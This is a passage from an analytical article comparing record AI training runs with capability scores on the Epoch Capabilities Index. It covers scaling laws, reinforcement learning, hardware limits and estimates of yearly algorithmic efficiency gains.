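which is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Nesov cites research in which repeating the text about five times was nearly as good as having five times more of it. That would raise the total to 2.4×10^26, about half of Grok 3's compute. Video and synthetic data could raise it further. Even so, a company that wants a model of GPT-4o's size will struggle to set a record through pretraining on text, however many chips it has.

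Memory also constrains serving. Nesov points out that Nvidia's usual servers link eight chips with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory between them, while its newer Blackwell racks link 72 chips with 14 to 20 terabytes. A model with several trillion parameters, at one byte each, doesn't fit in one of the older servers. The racks came out in 2024, but factories and builders need a year or two to deliver them in bulk. Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its main model until mid to late 2026, which is when Astra arrived. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size, so the timing is only suggestive.

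Someone replying to Nesov objects that DeepSeek serves its V3 model on units of 320 chips spread over 40 servers, which suggests that good engineering can get around the memory limit. Memory probably makes serving a very large model slow and expensive rather than impossible. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that may be reason enough not to train one.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

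GPT-5 is the clearest example of a company choosing a smaller training run while its resources were growing. Epoch AI attributes the choice to new reinforcement learning methods, which improved models using much less compute than further pretraining would have required. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in all later training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training produce the same performance.

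OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or scaled them up on a smaller model until the total training compute was just as large. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. The methods required many experiments, which are slower on a large model, as well as tasks and data that take months to prepare. Anthropic's models were also better than OpenAI's at coding. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, so another giant pretraining run can't have looked attractive.

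This account is an outside reconstruction, but the spending figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had the money for a larger run but spent it on other things.

The savings couldn't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this later training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then make the whole run much larger. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, though perhaps not for long.

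### Limits on the length of a run

A company without more chips can still train for longer, but only up to a point. A run that has to finish on a given date must start earlier if it is longer, with older chips and older algorithms. Suppose that progress in both makes each unit of spending more useful at a rate g per year. The value of a run of length L is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses rates of about 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for the performance of hardware per dollar. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own median is the same, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current rate of lengthening, leading models would reach this limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

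GPT-4 was trained for 95 days, far below the limit. A run of 8.6 months on the same cluster would have used 5.8×10^25 FLOP, more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so OpenAI could have beaten the eventual record for 2023 and 2024 without buying more chips. But it might not have wanted to, because the longer run would have used 2.8 times as much chip time and, according to the formula, been worth only about 45 per cent more.

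The record runs don't seem to be getting much longer, if the rough figures for Grok 3 and Astra are right. The lengthening in Epoch AI's data probably comes more from other leading models. A company with a smaller cluster can get close to the record by training for longer, so long runs would mainly help companies catch up. Once runs can't get any longer, the growth rate among leading models would drop from 4.8 to about 3.4 times a year unless developers added chips faster. They could build clusters more quickly or link several sites together, though companies have so far demonstrated such links only on a smaller scale.

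### Hardware or choice

The hardware explanation is stronger for the first flat stretch. By the end of 2024, the largest known run had used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, while the trend implied 12 to 18 times. Nesov thinks the biggest cluster before 2024 had at most 30,000 H100s, which would have allowed a run of about six times GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall. Its real share is probably larger, because 30,000 is his upper limit and few companies had anything close to it. Inexperience may also have held them back. According to another reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, developers need time to learn how to manage much bigger runs without ruining them.

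Companies' choices explain the remainder. If a large enough cluster existed in early 2024, the hardware would have allowed a run of 10^26 FLOP, but companies preferred models that were cheaper to serve.

The second flat stretch is different because, from mid-2025, at least one site could have completed a run of Astra's size in about 100 days. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, a total of 4.8×10^26 FLOP, which is enough to match Grok 3 or Grok 4. Nesov's rule of thumb, with Epoch AI's later estimate of the site's capacity, gives 18 runs a month. On either estimate, lack of hardware can't explain why the known record stayed at about 5×10^26 FLOP until September 2026.

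A large site isn't necessarily a large training cluster. Its owner may divide it among users, as with Fairwater Atlanta, which serves both Microsoft and OpenAI. The owner may also reserve much of the site for serving models, and the chips may not all be connected well enough for one run. The record also may not have been flat, because Anthropic had New Carlisle and could have done a large undisclosed run there.

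Hardware still helps to explain why Astra only doubled the record. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene had about 250,000 H100 equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026, the period in which OpenAI appears to have started the run. That is equivalent to 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, so Astra seems to have used nearly all of the site's capacity at the time. OpenAI either chose not to attempt a record in 2025 or lacked the time, but when it did attempt one, the site's capacity limited the size of the run.

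The next jump may also depend on the Abilene site. Infobae notes that the 400,000-GPU run Huang has described could fill the entire complex. That is about a million H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI projected Abilene would reach in November 2026. A 100-day run starting then would finish in February 2027. If release followed two to five months after training, as it did for Astra, the model would come out between April and July 2027.

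After that, bigger sites won't provide another jump for a while, because Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100 equivalents) until the second half of 2027. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.8×10^27 FLOP, roughly four times Astra's compute. To use much more compute than that before larger sites open, a company would have to train for longer, use 8-bit arithmetic or join several sites into one cluster.

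## Whether the largest run predicts the most capable model

Five models have set the known record for training compute since 2023. Two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score on a broad index of AI benchmarks when they came out. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did not, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra has no score on that index. The best score has risen fastest when the compute record was barely moving.

### What scaling laws predict

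Scaling laws relate the size of a training run to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs. It became known as the Chinchilla fit, after the model they trained to test it:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

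N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that remains however large the run is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. If a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as compute C rises:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)) ≈ C^(−0.15)

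Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with 2.4 times the compute of GPT-4, should therefore have a reducible loss about 13 per cent lower. For Grok 3, trained with 22 times the compute of GPT-4, the reduction should be about 38 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

The change in total loss is much smaller. In the fit, E is 1.69 and the reducible loss for a run of GPT-4's size is only about 0.14. The model would then assign the correct next token a probability of 16.1 per cent, as a geometric mean over all tokens, compared with 16.9 per cent for a run with 22 times the compute.

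Such a small change can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Loss is an average over all text, so the few tokens that decide whether a proof is right hardly affect it. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in 61 per cent.

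Scaling laws don't show how much more compute will raise a model's score on a particular test. They also assume the data and training method stay the same, and they describe only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To compare models released years apart, analysts need a scale that doesn't run out. Early models score close to zero on hard tests, and recent ones score close to 100 per cent on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Its central formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, is

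expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model (not compute), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the published scores. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and this overlap links old, easy tests to new, hard ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It sets the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences in points between models are meaningful.

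The same gain in ECI points can correspond to a much larger score increase on one benchmark than on another. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the expected score rises from 25 per cent for a model with an ECI of 140 to 72 per cent for a model with an ECI of 150. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it rises only from 39 to 59 per cent over the same range.

The index uses no data on compute or release dates, so it can be used to test whether compute predicts capability. But the spacing of the points depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that the index overestimates some models as a result.

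### What extra compute is worth in ECI points

The paper behind the index gives a way to connect it to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has several sizes trained by the same method, so differences in score within it should come mainly from compute. They fitted a line to each generation:

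capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The average value of k was 0.168 on the paper's original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 9 points, and a doubling adds about 3. The gain from a tenfold increase varies across the three generations, from about 7 to 11 points.

By this measure, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's extra compute over GPT-4 should have added 3 or 4 points, and Grok 3's about 12. These figures are rough because all the Llama models are far smaller than Grok 3 and the returns may shrink with size. In the third Llama generation, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times more compute and added 10 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion took six times more and added only 3.5.

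### The best score during the flat stretches

The next table compares the compute record with the best ECI score. The scores up to 2025 come from the edition that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch AI later put Astra at 166 to 167.

| Period | Compute record | Best ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | rose 2.4-fold | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3 |
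| June 2024 to mid-February 2025 | unchanged | 130.0 to 142.7 | 19 |
| Mid-February 2025 to September 2026 | roughly doubled | 142.7 to 166–167 | 15 to 16 |

The ninefold jump in training compute from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 3, which falls between the last two rows, did not raise the best score.

The first two rows together cover the first flat stretch in compute. Capability rose slowly for the first fifteen months, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra raised the compute record 2.4-fold, and very fast for the next eight, when the record didn't change. In the second flat stretch, capability rose fast throughout, even without counting Astra. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, a gain of 20 points in under sixteen months, while the known compute record rose by less than 10 per cent.

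The slow rate is the least certain number in the table. An earlier edition from Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, which hardly changes the rate, but the 90 per cent interval in the newer edition runs from 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's June 2023 revision of GPT-4 scored 121.9, and the gap between it and the original GPT-4 is larger than the whole rise in the first row. Even if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its interval, the best score would have risen by only about 7 points a year, half the later rate.

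The faster progress may not extend to everything models do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found a clear acceleration in three: the ECI, the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete half the time), and an index of mathematics tests. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

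From GPT-4 to Astra, the compute record rose about 45-fold and the best score rose about 40 points. At the rate found for the Llama models, a compute increase of that size would add about 15 points, or between 11 and 18 depending on the generation. Larger runs may therefore account for about a third of the improvement over three and a half years, but they explain very little about when it occurred.

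### The record runs one by one

The table lists the five record runs since 2023, each with the best score of any earlier model. The GPT-3.5 score comes from the older edition.

| Compute record | ECI | Best earlier score | Highest score at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | none | 126.2 (GPT-4) | Unknown |
| Grok 3 | 139.1 | 142.7 (o1) | No |
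| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | No, but very close |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166–167 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Yes |

GPT-4 is the clearest example of the largest run producing the best model. It used about eight times the compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 7 or 8 points higher on the index, almost exactly what one would expect from the Llama models. It then led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

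Part of that long lead may come from a gap in the data. Gemini 1.0 Ultra has no score, although Gemini 1.0 Pro, a smaller model Google released at about the same time, scored 116.9. If Ultra was better than GPT-4, GPT-4's lead lasted nine months instead of a year, and the 2023 compute record was also a capability record.

Grok 3 is the clearest case in which the largest run didn't produce the most capable model. It took about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored 3.6 points lower than OpenAI's o1, which had come out two months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 also scored slightly higher than Grok 3. Epoch AI doesn't list DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, among those above 10^25 FLOP, so Grok 3 probably took more than 45 times as much compute as V3.

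Grok 3's training run, the largest, probably did produce the best model without extended reasoning at the time. The version of Grok 3 with an ECI score appears to be the one without extended reasoning, since xAI's smaller reasoning model, Grok-3 mini, scored higher, at 141.0. It is therefore fairer to compare Grok 3 with other models of that type. It scored 3 points more than the previous best, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.8), and also beat GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days later.

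Epoch AI's own classification hides this because it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025 instead of February. Grok 3 is therefore grouped with the reasoning models, where it trails, and GPT-4.5 appears as the last model to set a record among those without reasoning.

Grok 4 came close to the overall lead. It scored 0.6 points below o3-pro, a gap smaller than the uncertainty on each score. Ho and colleagues gave Grok 4 the same score as o3. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 3 points higher than Grok 4, but Grok 4 scored almost 4 points higher than Claude Opus 4, and their intervals don't overlap.

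Grok 4 compares least favorably with o4-mini, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. o4-mini scored 146.4, practically the same as Grok 4, although Epoch AI believes that its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Developers often use a larger model to teach a small one, and if OpenAI did so, this figure leaves out some of the compute needed to produce o4-mini. But the compute record counts only the final run, and if that predicted capability, Grok 4 would have scored much higher than o4-mini.

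Astra's lead is less clear on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a different set of tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on it in September 2026. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Fable 5.1, so the model could have matched Astra with a smaller run or with one just as large.

Earlier record runs also had mixed results. In the older edition of the index, Megatron-Turing NLG had the highest score of its time, at 110.0. PaLM scored 114.6, below a version of GPT-3.5 that Epoch AI dates three weeks earlier. Neither result is strong evidence, because few benchmarks cover those models and the intervals on their scores are 20 to 30 points wide.

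The lead on the index also changes hands far more often than the compute record does. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The known compute record changed hands only twice over that period. Even if every record run had produced the best model at the time of its release, that model would soon have lost the lead to one trained with less compute or with an amount unknown outside the company.

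### GPT-4.5 as a further test

GPT-4.5 never held the compute record, but it was much larger than OpenAI's earlier models and did not get the new reasoning training, so it was a fairly direct test of what more pretraining could do in early 2025. Transformer reports that it was widely seen as disappointing, and many people took it as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

GPT-4.5's ECI score doesn't support that conclusion. It scored 137.6, compared with 129.4 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released three months before. That 8-point gain is more than twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also lies 2 points above the trend that Epoch AI fitted to the best models without reasoning, even though its own score, the last in that fit, pulls the line up.

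GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they could compare it with reasoning models. o1 scored 5 points higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about half as much compute as the lower figure for GPT-4.5 and a sixth as much as the higher one. More pretraining had improved OpenAI's model, but training models to reason had produced better ones that were smaller and took less compute.

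The result can't show whether GPT-4.5 got as much from its compute as it should have. Judging by the Llama models, compute alone would add 4 or 5 points if GPT-4.5 took three times as much compute as GPT-4, and 9 points if it took ten times as much. It scored 11 points more than GPT-4, but OpenAI had two years to improve its methods, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of compute.

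### Better methods

One explanation for these results is that training methods mattered more than the size of the run. The best evidence comes from models that companies released both with and without reasoning. The two models in each pair below share all or nearly all of their pretraining.

| Model | ECI without reasoning | ECI with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024 and January 2025) | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
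| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Excluding Google's early attempt, the gains are about 6 points. Judging by the Llama models, a developer would need four or five times more compute to get the same improvement from scale. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3.

The timing also favours this explanation. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini became the first reasoning model to lead the index. It scored 136.6, while no earlier model had scored above 130, and Epoch AI thinks it took less compute to train than GPT-4. The best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning.

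Ho and colleagues put the start of the acceleration earlier, in April 2024, and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated cases that had none, so the date is uncertain. But both dates are at least five months before Grok 3 broke the compute record, so that run can't have caused the acceleration.

Compute still matters as methods improve, because the new methods need a capable model to start from. They also use compute for reinforcement learning and for the experiments needed to develop it, and the record series leaves out most of that compute.

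### Differences between companies

Compute might still have a strong effect on capability even if comparisons between companies don't show it. A company with weaker methods can compensate with a larger run, in which case the largest run would come from a company that isn't the best at using compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University made this point about xAI, telling the publication Transformer that the company "tried to brute force their way to a result" with Grok.

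Five models from 2024 allow a rough check. Their compute estimates come from hardware or from parameters and tokens, so the comparison isn't circular.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0×10^24 | 124.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0×10^24 | 125.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9×10^24 | 129.1 |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 3.0×10^25 | 130.8 |
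| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 129.0 |

A line through these points rises by only about 3.6 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 8 within the Llama 3.1 family. Five models are too few for a precise slope, but the difference is what one would expect if companies with less compute had to use it more efficiently for anyone to notice their models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, matched Meta's largest model with a fifth of the compute.

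Comparing successive models from one company partly avoids this problem. xAI used about 15 times as much compute for Grok 3 as for Grok-2, and the score rose by 8 points, not far below the 11 that the Llama models suggest. But Grok 4 scored another 8 points higher with hardly any more compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 used three times as much compute as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day in May 2025, yet Opus 4 scored only 0.7 points higher.

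The ECI may also obscure the effect of compute, because companies aim for different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a programming benchmark, and worse on one involving images. Similarly, GPT-4.5 scored 3 points higher on the index than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, although OpenAI reportedly considered the Claude model better at coding.

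### Large pretraining combined with reinforcement learning

A third possibility is that very large pretraining runs are worthwhile only once a company can add equally good reinforcement learning. Transformer reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, has argued that pretraining isn't dead, but that reasoning has to catch up first. On this view, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came too early because they were large but lacked that reinforcement learning, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were smaller models that had it.

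Grok 4 fits this reading, since it scored 8 points higher than Grok 3 without a much larger run. That is slightly more than the 6 points reasoning added to the smaller models in the earlier table. Astra fits too, because it combined a record run with mature reinforcement learning and took the lead. OpenAI credits the combination of its investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

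If Astra's size had brought a large hidden benefit, however, its score should have been well above the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended to Astra's release date, gives a score of 165.3, with a 90 per cent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra is only 1 or 2 points above the line. Its record compute might instead have been necessary just to stay on trend. No model in the September table had beaten Claude Fable 5 in the twelve weeks before Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, was 2 points below the line.

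Nobody outside OpenAI can distinguish between these possibilities using a single model. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to a small and a large pretrained model and check whether the large one gains more. Developers may well have done this privately. The public scores best support the first explanation for 2024 and 2025, but they do not rule out this third one.

### Whether the fitted trend does better

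Unlike the record, the fitted trend is too steady to match changes in the best score. Compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, which at the Llama rate corresponds to a steady gain of about 6 ECI points a year. The best score rose by about 3 points a year in the slow period and 15 or more in the fast one. Even a constant rate of 9 points a year, the average of those two, would be 6 points a year too high in the slow period and 6 too low in the fast one.

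A straight line has only one slope, so it could not have predicted the change. Compute growth also didn't speed up enough to explain it, since adding the 2025 models raised the fitted rate only from 4.5 to 4.8 times a year. The compute trend and the best score rise together over many years, but this is weak evidence of a link because any two steadily growing quantities would do the same.

The fitted trend does better at predicting how many companies come close to the leader. At the end of 2023, no company besides OpenAI had a scored model within 5 points of GPT-4. By the end of 2024, eight other developers had matched or passed it: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. During those years, the compute of the ten largest models rose much faster than the record, as other developers caught up with GPT-4's scale. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft matched or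 passed GPT-4 with models that Epoch AI doesn't list above 10^25 FLOP.

Some of the apparent agreement between compute and capability is also circular. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their benchmark scores, and it appears to have done the same for GPT-4o and for the lower GPT-4.5 figure. If Anthropic improves a model through better methods alone, the higher scores can lead to a higher compute estimate. The fitted trend then rises with capability even if the training runs haven't grown.

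Epoch AI reduces the problem by calibrating its estimates on efficient models, but can't eliminate it. The problem is worst for 2023 and 2024, when these estimates cover many of the leading models. It mostly disappears after that because Epoch AI doesn't infer compute from scores for reasoning models, and none of the thirteen models that led the index between September 2024 and August 2026 has a compute figure in Epoch AI's list. Nobody has published the compute for these models, which would best show whether compute still predicts capability.

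## Adjusting compute for better algorithms and later training

If better methods explain more of the recent progress than bigger runs do, one response is to count the methods as extra compute. Researchers call the result effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed for the same performance. If it grows by a constant factor a each year, a run of C operations counts as C × a^t when it takes place t years after the base year. Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP in the base year and repeats a run of the same size two years later. If a is 3, the second run counts as 2×10^25 × 3² = 1.8×10^26 FLOP, nine times as much as the first.

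The difficulty is choosing a. Published central estimates run from about 3 to 60, and the error compounds every year.

### Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded how well each predicted text from standard collections. They then took the formula behind the Chinchilla fit and let both of its terms shrink with time:

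loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, and p and q set how fast newer methods reduce the loss for a given number of parameters N and tokens D. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers pretraining only.

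In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues measured capability instead of loss. Among the most capable models of their time, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, or about 7 ECI points. The slope from the Llama models, k, is 0.168, so matching that gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. The result depends heavily on k, because if compute raises capability less, more of the observed progress must come from better methods. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, and the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

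The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate line to the compute of models at each of several capability levels. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold fall per year, and the median gives 16-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

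| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | Scaling law with a time trend, fitted to text prediction |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Rise in capability at fixed compute |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× | Falling compute at fixed capability |

Catch-up rates are wrong for adjusting the compute of a record run, because a follower can train on the output of a stronger model, while a company building the strongest model has nothing better to copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

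A line fitted through only a few models can also have an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12 times a year, or more than 200 million.

The lower estimates are uncertain too, because the 2024 fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If companies with more compute also have better methods, the fit can't separate the two effects. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Recalculating with updated data also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

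Other estimates cluster at the low end. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Epoch AI article gives its author's current guess as a factor of 10 a year once later training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The author, who also worked on both papers by Ho and colleagues, says this guess might change from day to day.

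### The flat stretches in effective compute

The adjustment has to be applied to a newer run, because an old record-holder doesn't improve with time. For the first flat stretch, the table below uses Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released 16 months after GPT-4 and came close to the record. For the second, it uses GPT-6 Astra and assumes that its compute was twice Grok 3's.

| Assumed gain per year | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1-405B | Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra |
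|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8× | 2× |
| 3× | 8× | 11× |
| 6× | 21× | 32× |
| 20× | 110× | 200× |
| 60× | 470× | 1,100× |

With any assumed gain above about 1.5 times a year, both increases exceed the threefold limit for a flat stretch. How far they exceed it depends almost entirely on the assumed rate, because physical compute only about doubles in both columns.

Better algorithms benefit the models behind the trend as well as the record runs, so a fair comparison applies the efficiency gain of 3 times a year to both. This raises the trend from 4.8 to about 14 times a year, and the record falls behind it by the same factor as before. The record's adjusted rises of 8 and 11 times happen to match what the unadjusted trend would have given over the same periods, but that comparison adjusts only the record, so it doesn't show that algorithms made up for the missing compute.

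A constant rate of efficiency improvement can't explain the timing of progress either. At the Llama rate of about 9 ECI points for each tenfold rise in compute, growth in the record run's compute accounts for nearly all of the small rise in the best score between March 2023 and June 2024, so efficiency would hardly have needed to improve. From then until February 2025, efficiency would have had to improve by a factor of more than 100 per year.

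For the period since, the estimate of efficiency gains depends on how much compute o1 took, which OpenAI hasn't published. If o1, which had the best score at the start, took as much compute as Grok 3, efficiency must have improved about 30-fold a year to reach Astra's score. If o1 took only as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, most of the difference in score could come from Astra's larger run, and efficiency need only have improved fivefold a year.

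### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Multiplying by a yearly factor assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Suppose instead that the reducible loss is u × C^(−m) with an old method and v × C^(−n) with a new one, and that n is larger than m, so the new method improves faster with scale. The old method matches a new run of size C only with (u/v)^(1/m) × C^(n/m) operations. Dividing by C gives

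efficiency gain = (u/v)^(1/m) × C^(n/m − 1)

The gain now grows with the size of the run. If companies increase compute by a factor of g each year, the measured gain grows by a factor of g^(n/m − 1) a year, even if nobody invents anything.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this kind of gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and compared them with LSTMs, the previous standard. The transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Most of the other changes they tested, such as different optimisers and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute. Together, these changes saved about the same proportion at every size.

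They then extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, roughly the size of a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers gives a gain of 352 times, and a better balance between parameters and training tokens gives a further gain of 3.7 times. Everything else in their reconstruction contributes a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400 times, compared with the 22,000 times that the 2024 estimate implies over roughly a decade.

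The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. The gain of modern transformers over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year as training runs get larger, but the gain from adding a mixture-of-experts design to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

This matters for both flat stretches because they began after developers had adopted transformers and the better balance. On this account, the historical rate of 3 times a year largely reflects those two inventions and the growth in compute that made them effective. A run of the same size two years later would gain only from what developers had invented in between, and that gain could be far smaller or far larger than ninefold.

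The experiments are too small to settle the question. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. Estimates of the transformer's value at large scale vary widely, from 7 times in the 2024 study to between 10 and 50 times in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Versions of the 2024 study's formula in which the exponents changed over time also fitted almost as well as the one with constant exponents, so the study's data can't show which kind of progress took place.

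Scale dependence also can't explain why models kept improving while the known record hardly grew. Epoch AI's article attributes more of that improvement to better data, since developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data in their experiments, and their study stops in 2023. Scale dependence is therefore a stronger objection to a fixed yearly multiplier than to the idea of efficiency gains. It is still reasonable to use the multiplier to compare two runs of similar size a year apart, but not to extend it over a decade or from small models to record runs.

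### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

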